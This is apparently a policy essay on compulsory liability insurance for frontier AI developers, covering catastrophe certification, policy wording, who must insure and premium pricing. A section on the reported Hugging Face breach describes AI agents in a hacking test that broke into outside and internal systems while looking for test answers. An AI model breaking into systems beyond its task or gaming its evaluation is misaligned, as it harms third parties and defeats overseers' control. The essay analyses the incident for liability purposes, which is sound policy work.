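US terrorism insurance law commits the federal government to share insurers' largest terrorism losses, but only for attacks that the Secretary of the Treasury certifies. U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Attorney General on whether the act was violent or dangerous, whether it did damage in the United States (with a few exceptions abroad), and whether individuals committed it to coerce the population or influence the government. The Secretary cannot certify an act that caused $5 million or less in insured property and casualty losses. The Secretary cannot delegate the certification decision, and courts cannot review it.

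This gives every insurer the same answer, but the politician who decides has a conflict of interest, because their department pays if the answer is yes. In an AI scheme, they would have a further conflict if the government regarded the developer as a national asset.

US nuclear law gives a similar decision to a regulator. Operators lose certain defences only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was not one, so the operator kept those defences. An AI statute should give the certifier published criteria and a deadline, allow appeals, and state which rules apply if the certifier does nothing. Victims should also be able to sue under ordinary law while they wait for a decision.

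### Which year's policy pays

An occurrence policy pays for harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim claims decades later. A claims-made policy pays for claims that arrive during the policy year, usually only if the harm happened after a date stated in the policy. Suppose a model writes faulty code for a medical device in 2027, the device starts injuring patients in 2029, and they sue in 2033. The insurer from 2029 pays under an occurrence policy, whereas the insurer from 2033, if there is one, pays under a claims-made policy.

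Occurrence cover protects the patients better because it still applies if the developer goes bankrupt, but it is harder to sell. The insurer has to set its price in 2029 for lawsuits that may not arrive until much later, as insurers did with asbestos. That is unattractive to insurers when, as Trout and colleagues note, the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months.

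Claims-made cover lets insurers adjust prices every year and add an exclusion when the first lawsuits appear, just before most victims claim. If the developer has closed by then, there may be no policy in force. A legislature that accepts claims-made policies should therefore require tail cover, which pays claims that arrive after the policy ends, and should make developers pay for it in advance. The tail cover needs to last as long as the liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive generally ends claims ten years after a product reaches the market, but allows 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

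Hidden damage can be hard to assign to a year under an occurrence policy. If an AI agent plants a backdoor in a hospital's network in 2027 and a criminal uses it in 2030, the harm could belong to either year. The policy has to specify whether coverage depends on when the backdoor was planted or when the damage occurred.

### One event or thousands

Policies often set deductibles and limits per event, so the number of events can matter more than the size of the loss. Suppose a fault in the invented developer's model costs 5,000 businesses $1 million each, for a total of $5 billion. The developer's insurance has a limit of $300 million per event and no annual limit.

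| Deductible per event | Insurer pays if this is one event | Insurer pays if these are 5,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $300 million | $4.5 billion |
| $10 million | $300 million | Nothing |

No sensible insurer would sell the first policy without an annual limit, but one wouldn't help the developer in the bottom right corner of the table, because each of the 5,000 losses is below the deductible.

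Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Juries gave different answers for different insurers because the policy wordings differed. The usual tests ask whether losses happened close together in time and place, which makes little sense for a model that runs in many places at once. Trout and colleagues propose that the contract state what links losses into a single event, for example whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as one loss. A legislature could write the same rule into the policy it requires, with a time limit so that new losses from an old fault aren't added to the same event indefinitely.

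Severity thresholds also need a rule for when separate harms count as one incident. If 60 users come to serious harm in separate conversations with the same chatbot over a year, SB 53 doesn't specify whether that is a "single incident".

### The Hugging Face breach as a claim

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test.

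A policyholder normally has to tell its insurer promptly about anything that could lead to a claim. In the OpenAI incident, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A scheme that relied on the developer to report first would have lost time. Victims should be able to notify the developer's insurer directly, and the insurer shouldn't deny them payment because the developer gave notice late. Any duty to report the incident to the government would be separate.

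An insurer might also argue that OpenAI already knew about the problem, since claims-made policies commonly exclude problems that the customer knew about before the policy began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, says the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. If OpenAI had bought a claims-made policy with this exclusion on 1 July, a court would have had to decide whether missing a warning counts as knowing.

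**Evidence.** Hugging Face could examine its own systems. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack, so it used an open model to review more than 17,000 actions (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Only OpenAI had the full record of what its agents did and why. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked for that record, but OpenAI had not publicly agreed to share it when Jacobs wrote.

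OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published 91 pages. But it asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the evidence about whether OpenAI was careless would come from May and June. A claimant therefore needs a right to earlier records, including the agents' actions and messages, the model version and the safeguard settings. Trout and colleagues see evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress forensic findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. The EU directive counters this by letting courts presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer defies a court order to disclose evidence.

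**Cause and fault.** OpenAI has admitted that its models broke in, so causation is unusually easy to prove. Fault is less clear. Delangue calls the breach an autonomous attack, while some security researchers blame people who failed to isolate the test environment, as Jacobs reports. Strict liability would make that dispute irrelevant. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have a stronger claim if it agreed with the researchers. It could also cite OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which states that the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have detected the incident. OpenAI could reply that measuring a model's hacking ability requires looser safeguards, but that doesn't obviously explain why nobody was running the detectors.

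OpenAI's insurer might also invoke the usual exclusion in liability policies for injury that the policyholder "expected or intended". National Law Review expects insurers to cite this exclusion when an AI system acts by itself. The agents were trying to get in, but OpenAI is the policyholder, and nothing public suggests that it intended the breach. A policy can prevent the argument by stating that an agent's goals are not the policyholder's intentions.

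**Coverage.** The definitions discussed above give different results for the same breach.

| Wording | Would the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Trout's Critical AI Occurrence | Unclear. It would have to be an event that easily could have caused a catastrophe, and Trout names nobody to decide that. |
| SB 53's catastrophic risk | The conduct probably fits, because the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control. The loss would have to exceed $1 billion, and no public account suggests that it did. |
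| US terrorism insurance law | No. Agents are not "individuals", and they wanted test answers, not political influence. |
| CG 40 47 | The exclusion applies but changes little, because standard general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property. |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Yes, so it would remove cover from an errors-and-omissions policy that might otherwise have paid. |

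SB 53 also has a reporting category that requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applies.

Hugging Face could claim for investigators, staff time, repairs and any business it lost. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for security research, but that doesn't measure Hugging Face's loss. Suppose Hugging Face could prove $8 million and had a cyber policy with a $1 million deductible. Its insurer would pay $7 million and could then try to recover that sum from OpenAI. Hugging Face would have to claim the other $1 million from OpenAI itself. If OpenAI's liability policy had a $10 million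 deductible, OpenAI would pay the full $8 million itself. The agents also got into other third parties' systems, according to Axios, so the policy's aggregation wording would determine whether OpenAI could combine the losses to exceed the deductible.

None of this money is paid unless somebody claims it, and Delangue has chosen not to sue. But a public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A liability policy might cover OpenAI's legal fees in such a case, but a court order to change its conduct would not create damages for an insurer to pay.

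## Deciding who must carry insurance, and how much

A developer can pay damages out of its own money, so a law that also requires it to buy insurance needs a further justification. The usual one is that developers are judgment-proof, meaning they don't have enough money to pay the damages they could owe, though this is less true of richer developers.

### How much money the cover adds

The invented developer, with $20 billion in assets and no insurance, expects to pay $39 million of its $75 million yearly expected loss. Suppose the law makes it buy $2 billion of cover that pays once its own assets have run out. Only the largest loss, $200 billion, would exceed those assets, and courts could then collect $22 billion instead of $20 billion. Because that loss has a one in 5,000 chance of happening each year, the cover raises the expected amount collected by $0.4 million a year.

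A firm with the same model and risks but only $0.5 billion in assets would expect to pay $12.6 million a year without insurance. The same policy would help pay for both the $5 billion loss and the largest loss.

| Developer's assets | Expected payments without insurance | Expected payments with $2 billion of cover on top | Expected loss still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $39.0 million | $39.4 million | $35.6 million |
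| $0.5 billion | $12.6 million | $23.0 million | $52.0 million |

The cover increases payments by 1% for the rich developer and by 83% for the poor one. A much larger policy would still make little difference to the rich developer's payments. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that any company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, spread over several policies. Cover of that size would raise the rich developer's expected payments to only $43 million.

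Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund the paper. He previously thought the main reason to require insurance was that developers might be unable to pay large judgments, and he writes that he was surprised to conclude that it is not. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt them. When he wrote the paper, a judgment that size could have bankrupted many of the startups, but Anthropic, for one, has since become far richer.

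He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI much differently if the companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times, though this is only an intuition. He thinks developers neglect catastrophic risks mainly because they are racing for market share, competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for, and founders tend to be overconfident.

For rich developers, then, the added money is a weaker reason for compulsory cover than inspection and pricing by an outsider who loses money if the developer is careless. This affects which part of a loss the policy should pay. An insurer that pays only after the developer's $20 billion has gone expects to pay $0.4 million a year, which would hardly cover one inspector. If the same $2 billion policy pays first, the insurer expects to pay $20.4 million a year and has a reason to care about all three losses. According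 to Trout, Weil prefers cover to start when the company's assets run out, because the developer then keeps more of its own money at risk. That works well for the poor firm, but with a rich developer it removes most of the insurer's reason to inspect.

### Which developers must have cover

A statute can decide which developers must carry insurance by setting a threshold for training compute, revenue, model capabilities or how widely their models are used, but developers can find ways to stay outside any of these thresholds.

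| Threshold | How a developer can stay below it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Train a small model on a large model's answers, which copies much of its ability cheaply | Better methods reach the same ability with less computing power |
| Revenue | Sell nothing yet, or put the model in a separate company | Inflation brings in firms that pose little risk |
| Measured capability | Test badly, or skip a test | Models reach full marks on the test, or new software makes an old model more capable |
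| Scale of deployment | Use the model only in-house, or publish its parameters so that nobody can count the users | A few customers run agents that do the work of thousands of people |

A threshold based on computing power has the advantage that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. But if the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a developer could use one twenty-seventh as much to match a model that had been just above the threshold.

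An agency could adjust the threshold every year, but the statute has to define the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to cover the few most capable developers, the threshold should rise as they build larger models. It should fall if the purpose is to cover every model that can do a particular kind of damage. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous in 2030, even if better models existed, and a much smaller firm might be able to train it by then. The two purposes are easy to confuse because today they cover the same companies.

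A revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. SB 53, for example, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a developer can have low revenue and still operate at a large scale, as Trout's figures for xAI show. In December 2024 the company was earning about $100 million a year but controlled a supercomputer with 200,000 advanced chips, and three months later investors valued it at $80 billion. A revenue threshold also exempts the developers whose victims would gain most from insurance, as the example of the firm with $0.5 billion shows. Trout suggests instead that smaller developers, if the law covers them, could carry less insurance in proportion to their activity.

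Capability is the measure closest to the risk being insured, but somebody has to choose the tests, run them and decide what score counts. Deployment matters because a fault in a widely used model can hurt more people. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign that a general-purpose model has a large reach. Neither capability nor deployment can be measured before the model exists. A sensible statute would therefore use compute to decide who must register and submit to tests, then capability and deployment to decide how much cover they need. It would also let the agency add a developer below the compute threshold if its model reaches the qualifying score on the same tests.

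### When the duty starts

A duty to insure that starts when a model is released would miss harm from testing and internal use, though release is the simplest starting point because everyone can see it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the same could happen at a company that had never released anything. A developer could also use a powerful model internally for years to write software or do research, with no duty to insure it.

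Starting the insurance requirement when training begins closes that gap, but neither the developer nor an insurer knows then what the model will be able to do. US rules for rocket launches offer a way to handle this. Under eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, nobody may begin a launch without showing that they can pay for an accident. The company normally has to send proof of insurance at least 30 days beforehand, and the regulator can change the required amount if it learns something new before the launch activity ends.

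An AI statute could require a provisional amount of cover before a large training run, then reset the amount before the model gets access to the internet or the company's own systems, and again before release. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes policies that cover everything a developer does. The insurer would make a new assessment after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run, the publication of a model's parameters, or capabilities beyond those it had evaluated. Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy.

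A developer could try to avoid the training trigger by calling each run an update to an older model. Adding up all the computing power that went into a model, as SB 53 does, would prevent that. It is harder to define when the duty to insure ends. Insurance for an orbital launch can generally stop 30 days after the rocket releases its payload, but people can keep using a published model indefinitely, so the statute has to specify how many years of cover the developer must buy.

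### Trout's two mandates

Insurers can offer only a limited amount of cover in total, so the choice of who must insure affects how much each can be required to carry. Trout compares two ways of using that limited cover.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that deploy their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
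| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Insurers with strong credit ratings, and no captives |

He expects insurers to be willing to sell the cover the broad mandate requires. They would compete for customers and claims data, and would mostly wait for losses before trying to price the risk accurately. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. Even if the law banned catastrophe exclusions, these risks would be a small part of a large portfolio, and no insurer would set up a specialised organisation to study them.

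Trout also thinks the broad mandate addresses the wrong accidents. A chatbot that invents company policies annoys the customers who pay for it, so its developer already has a commercial reason to fix it. Customers have much less reason to pay for precautions against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

Under the narrow mandate, an insurer that stood to lose $2 billion on each of a few developers would have to study how a catastrophe might happen and how to prevent it, rather than wait for losses. Trout expects that one specialised insurer would end up covering the whole industry. That insurer would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. If several insurers competed, one could pay for research that made a developer safer and then lose that developer to a rival.

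Trout's proposed limit is at least four times what he thinks insurers would sell. From conversations with insurers, he reports that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of coverage at a very high price, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. He doesn't name the insurers, but his estimate fits the public information, since OpenAI's reported $300 million policy is the largest of this kind that anyone has described. To make up the difference, he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool if the developers didn't.

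The narrow mandate is better if that new insurer appears. If it doesn't, the law either stops frontier development because developers can't buy a policy, which Trout calls a pyrrhic victory, or goes unenforced. A statute needs to specify what developers must do until the insurer exists. The narrow mandate also doesn't help the victims of a smaller firm that trains a dangerous model after the frontier has moved on. A lower insurance requirement for such firms would be worth having even if it did little to improve safety, because it would provide more money to compensate those victims.

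### Choosing the amount

**A fixed sum** is the easiest rule to enforce. SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a forum post with figures from 2022, says US airlines needed $20 million of cover per aircraft for harm to people on the ground and damage to property. For passengers, they needed $300,000 multiplied by 75% of the number of seats, or $45 million for a 200-seat plane. The number of seats limits how many passengers one crash can kill, but an AI model has no comparable number. A legislature could base the sum on how much computing power customers use, but one customer with a dangerous purpose might do more harm than a million with ordinary ones.

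The requirement can be set at **the most the market will sell**, which avoids demanding a policy that doesn't exist. The rocket rules use this amount as a ceiling, and the regulator decides how much insurance is available worldwide "at a reasonable cost". SWK notes that it's not entirely clear what "reasonable" means, though the regulator has cited NASA's practice of comparing the price of insurance with the cost of the mission. But this approach gives insurers control over the requirement. If an accident scares them into withdrawing, the amount developers must carry falls just when the danger looks greatest.

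Weil isn't worried that some developers will find insurance too expensive, because a developer that can't afford its premium probably shouldn't be doing what it is doing. This argument assumes that the premium reflects the developer's own risk, so it doesn't apply when insurers refuse to cover any developer because they don't understand the technology.

Weil's own approach is to require **cover that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities**. He presented it in a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). The summary gives no formula. A made-up schedule might require $100 million for every frontier model, $500 million if the model can break into well-defended networks without human help, and $2 billion if it can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. For each step, the statute or an agency would have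 to specify the test, who runs it and the pass mark. A developer whose model scored just below the $2 billion step would need only $500 million of cover, so it would have a strong reason not to test thoroughly for the biological-weapons capability.

Weil argues that a government could run compulsory insurance without AI expertise, since it would only set minimum amounts of cover and check that insurers were solvent. That argument is hard to reconcile with minimums that depend on capability. Independent evaluators could run the tests, but an official would still have to decide that a certain score requires $2 billion of cover rather than $500 million. If insurers made that decision, they would be setting how much insurance the law requires people to buy from them.

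### The maximum probable loss for a rocket launch

US regulators already calculate a required amount for an activity that has produced almost no claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, calls it the maximum probable loss. FAA (2021) described the method in a report to Congress. For harm to the public, it works like this:

1. The launch company gives the FAA data on the rocket, its planned route, how it might fail and the people and buildings at risk.
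2. The FAA's software simulates thousands of accidents, covering each moment at which the rocket could fail and each way it could behave afterwards. Each accident has a probability and a number of casualties, meaning people killed or seriously injured.
3. The FAA adds up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.
4. It takes the largest number of casualties that has at least a one-in-10-million chance of occurring.
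5. It multiplies that number by $3 million and adds an estimate for damaged property.
6. The company must insure for the result, up to $500 million or the most that the world market sells at a reasonable cost, whichever is lower.

Suppose a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of at least 10 casualties, a one-in-10-million chance of at least 40 and a one-in-100-million chance of at least 100. The FAA would use 40 casualties, which comes to $120 million. With $20 million for property, the company would need $140 million of cover. A separate calculation for government property and staff uses a threshold of one in 100,000 and a cap of $100 million.

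A committee that advises the FAA recommended moving the threshold from one in 10 million to one in a million. In the example, that would cut the insurance required for casualties from $120 million to $30 million. It would also shift risk to taxpayers, because the US government covers claims above the required insurance, up to a limit, if Congress approves the money. The August 2026 text of the rules still has the old threshold. The proposals the FAA announced in November are about flight safety, according to *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

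The $3 million per casualty is the weakest number in the calculation. The FAA chose it in 1988, when juries often awarded about $1 million for a death in a transport accident, so it was cautious at the time. A study for the FAA later suggested roughly doubling it. GAO, which audits for Congress, warned in *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) that the figure was probably too low and could leave the government paying more than intended. In September 2025 the FAA told GAO that it planned to propose a change in early 2026. The August 2026 rules still have the old caps as well. An AI statute should raise any fixed amount automatically with inflation, so that increases don't depend on an agency finding time to make them.

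The method shows that regulators can set an amount without a history of claims, because no licensed launch had killed or seriously injured a member of the public when the FAA wrote its report. This works for rockets because engineers know how debris falls, but nobody can yet list the ways a frontier model might cause a disaster and give each a credible probability. Applying the method to the invented developer, whose probabilities are assumed, shows how much those probabilities matter. The thresholds here are yearly because a developer's operations, unlike a launch, have no natural end.

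| Rarest loss that counts | Calculated amount | Amount after a $500 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | $100 million | $100 million |
| One in 1,000 years | $5 billion | $500 million |
| One in 10,000 years | $200 billion | $500 million |

At the one-in-1,000 threshold, an analyst who put the chance of the $5 billion loss at 0.05% instead of 0.5% would calculate a requirement of $100 million instead of $5 billion. At the one-in-10-million threshold used for rockets, the requirement would be $200 billion before the cap. If a legislature copied the rocket rules, the cap it chose would therefore usually determine how much insurance was required. The calculation might still be worth doing, because the agency would have to publish the accidents it had considered and outsiders could point out any it had missed.

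### Letting developers use their own money

A rocket company doesn't have to buy insurance if it can show in another way that it could pay claims, such as by placing money in escrow. The same option in an AI law would let any rich developer avoid insurers. Trout thinks this would lose most of the benefit of a mandate, and he would ban captives for the same reason.

The running example suggests that he is right about rich developers. If the invented developer set aside $2 billion of its $20 billion instead of buying a policy, victims would lose only $0.4 million a year in expected payments, but no outsider would have a financial reason to inspect it. A legislature that mainly wants victims to be paid can accept a developer's own money, provided that other creditors can't take it first. If it wants someone with money at stake to inspect developers, it has to make them buy at least part of their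 cover from someone else.

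## Setting premiums for losses insurers can pay

An insurer has to charge enough to pay claims, cover its running costs and give investors a return on the money that stands behind the policy. One formula includes all three:

Premium = (expected loss + cost of capital held) ÷ (1 − expense share)

The expected loss here includes only what the insurer expects to pay, not the full harm. Capital is money the insurer keeps available for a bad year. Investors could lose that money, so they want a higher return than a safe investment would give them. The extra return is the cost of capital. Expenses include commissions, salaries, inspections and taxes. If expenses take 15% of each premium, 85 cents of every dollar is left for claims and investors, so the formula divides by 0.85.

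Suppose the invented developer buys a policy that pays the first $2 billion of any loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for $100 million losses, another $10 million for the $5 billion loss (0.5% of the $2 billion limit) and $0.4 million for the $200 billion loss. The total is $20.4 million, about 1% of the limit. If capital costs 8% a year and the insurer holds the full $2 billion, it needs another $160 million a year to pay investors. The table shows the resulting premium and the premiums for two smaller policies.

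| Policy | Expected payout per year | Premium if the insurer holds the full limit | Premium if it holds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion of loss | $20.4 million | $212 million (10.6% of the limit) | $118 million (5.9%) |
| First $300 million of loss | $11.6 million | $41.8 million (13.9%) | $27.7 million (9.2%) |
| $300 million, after a $100 million deductible | $1.6 million | $30.1 million (10.0%) | $16.0 million (5.3%) |

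Trout thinks a few insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. They would probably charge about 6% to 10% of the limit. Most of the table's figures are in or near that range, but this doesn't show that the invented probabilities are realistic, because an insurer that held the full limit in capital and expected never to pay a claim would still charge 9.4%. Quotes of this size may therefore depend more on how much capital insurers would set aside than on how dangerous they think AI is.

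Other technology insurance is much cheaper. Trout gives typical premiums of 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology errors-and-omissions cover. Pooling explains much of the difference. At a 0.5% premium, and with the same assumptions about expenses and capital, a cyber insurer could afford to hold capital equal to only about 5% of each customer's limit, even if it never paid a claim. An insurer with only five customers, all frontier developers, can't rely on pooling as much.

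The cost of capital can also make a fair price look excessive. Insurers often judge prices by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Trout says they usually aim for 40% to 60%, and that a ratio below 40% suggests overpricing. The $212 million premium has an expected loss ratio of under 10%, and in about nine years out of ten the actual ratio would be zero. A statute that lets a regulator reject excessive premiums should therefore require it to allow for the cost of capital, and specify who decides how much capital is reasonable.

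Some pricing models replace the capital term with a direct charge for bad years. The simulation in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) adds a "stress" charge to expected loss and expenses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Adding the full average raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administration from 4.5% to 79.8%, while adding 30% of it raised the rate only from 1.7% to 23.8%. Higher premiums also drove some customers away. These results are simulated, but they show how an insurer can go bankrupt even when it estimates the average loss well.

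### Choosing what the price rises with

Underwriters usually split expected loss into how often claims occur (frequency) and how much each one costs (severity). A 10% annual chance of paying $100 million and a 0.5% annual chance of paying $2 billion both produce an expected loss of $10 million a year, but the insurer needs 20 times as much money available to cover the second.

Insurers also need a unit, called the exposure base, for measuring frequency. Car insurers can charge by the mile, for example, because each mile is another chance to crash.

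| Exposure base | Advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Accountants already audit it | A powerful model that the developer uses only in-house |
| Usage, such as requests or text processed | It counts the chances for ordinary mistakes | The difference between summarising a memo and controlling a pump |
| Computing power | It includes training and testing as well as sales | How dangerous the resulting model is |
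| Number of agents | It reflects how much the system does without people | What each agent has permission to do |

Trout and colleagues consider revenue a crude basis for premiums, because a firm that occasionally uses AI to summarise documents may earn as much as one that runs many AI customer-service agents. They would prefer to measure usage directly, with data from the company that supplies the model, much as some car insurers collect data from a device in the car.

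Usage is a less suitable basis for pricing a frontier developer's largest risks, which probably depend more on what the model can do than on how much people use it. A developer's premium could therefore have two parts. Suppose the invented developer's model performs 1 billion tasks a year and all the $100 million losses come from ordinary use. The expected cost of those losses, $10 million a year, is then one cent per task, and the insurer would charge that rate for each task. For larger losses, it would add a separate charge for each model, based on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

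For businesses that deploy agents, insurers can price a much smaller unit, such as a single task. Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 agent tasks for four kinds of customer. Charging every customer of a product the same price missed a task's expected cost by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for a price based on the customer, the task and a log of the agent's actions. Much of that improvement probably comes from using the same rules to calculate both the losses and the prices. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by those rules, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

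The simulation's result about flat prices is easier to believe. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and dropped out. The remaining customers were riskier, so the flat price had to rise. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined job and fixed permissions. They exclude open-ended exploration and self-improving systems, so the method wouldn't help price much of a frontier developer's own research.

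### Estimating losses without a claims history

An underwriter with no claims record can start with tests. Trout and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency of losses from performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails under normal conditions. Severity can be estimated from similar accidents that didn't involve AI, and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do as much damage as possible.

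Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 of 10,000 test runs and customers will use it for 10 million similar tasks a year. The underwriter would then expect about 2,000 serious mistakes a year. If 1% of them lead to a claim and the average claim costs $50,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year.

This works only for failures common enough to appear in testing. If the agent had made no mistakes in those 10,000 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or up to 3,000 mistakes a year. No practical number of test runs could establish that a disaster has a one in 5,000 chance of happening each year, particularly if it requires an attacker and an unlucky combination of circumstances.

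Rare disasters call for a scenario model, which breaks one kind of event into steps and estimates each step separately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that cyber insurers have pushed for models that give an expected yearly loss in dollars. It also notes that attackers adapt to new defences, so models built on past attacks soon go out of date.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents one such model for criminals and other attackers who use AI. It covers nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For each scenario, the model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The team first estimated these quantities without AI, then estimated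 how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The full set of scenarios required thousands of estimates, so the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer then sampled repeatedly from each estimate's range to produce a range for the total damage.

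The best AI models of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The size of the increase is much less certain. For ransomware, the human experts' estimates of the added damage were sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The two sets of estimates were close for the chance of success but not for the number of attackers, the number of attempts or the damage. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the starting value without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

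Estimates of total losses can be far off partly because they multiply several uncertain quantities. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $50 million a year. If AI raised all four quantities by half, the total would be about five times as large, or $253 million. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates were twice the true value, the estimated total would be 16 times the true value.

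An underwriter would also have to estimate how much of the damage to society would become claims against one developer. If AI added $200 million of damage, attackers used this developer's model for 10% of it, and victims could collect for 20% of that, the insurer would expect to pay $4 million. The share victims could collect for depends on the liability rule, and would be close to zero under Ball's shield for certified developers.

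The cost of capital makes the premium less sensitive to these errors than the expected loss is, at least when the underwriter overestimates the risk. Suppose the insurer holds the full $2 billion and charges $212 million. If the true chance of the $5 billion loss is a tenth of what the underwriter assumed, the correct premium is $202 million. If it is ten times the assumed chance, the correct premium is $318 million, so the insurer is charging a third too little.

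### Adjusting the price for one developer

An insurer can raise or lower its base price for features of the system and the company. Trout and colleagues would ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it and which industry uses it, since a mistake is likely to cost more in financial services than in managing a shop's stock. They would also give larger discounts for stronger safeguards. For example, a defence against hidden instructions would earn a larger discount if it separates an agent's commands from the data it reads, which guarantees that certain attacks will fail, than if it tries to recognise suspicious text, which a creative attacker can get past.

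American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of companies that covers US nuclear plants, already prices this way. It employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect the plants and use their findings to set an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports and with a safety index, usually private, kept by the industry's safety institute. That suggests the ratings reflect actual safety, although all three measures could miss the same risks. Trout and colleagues say that engineering findings have changed nuclear premiums by up to about 40%, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

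Discounts that large would be hard to justify by lower expected claims alone under the $2 billion policy. If the hypothetical developer eliminated all its risk but the insurer still had to hold $2 billion, the premium would fall only 11%, from $212 million to $188 million. The insurer can offer a bigger discount only if it can hold less capital for a safer developer. If the insurer's supervisor sets capital as a fixed share of the limit, it can't do that, and careful developers will pay nearly as much as careless ones. The capital rule should therefore let an insurer hold less capital when it has good evidence of lower risk.

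In this example, the insurer would reward precautions according to how much they reduce its own expected payouts. The $5 million safeguards that halve the chance of the $5 billion loss save the insurer an expected $5 million a year, so it could cut the premium by $5.9 million. The $30 million measure that prevents the $200 billion loss saves the insurer only $0.4 million, because the policy pays at most $2 billion. No ordinary rating factor would make that measure worth buying, so the developer would need to pay a separate charge for losses above the limit.

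### Failures that happen together

An insurer can hold less than the full limit on every policy only if its customers are unlikely to have large losses at the same time. Suppose five developers like the invented one each buy a $2 billion policy from one insurer, which holds $5 billion. If their losses are independent, three or more will use up their limits in the same year about once in 700,000 years.

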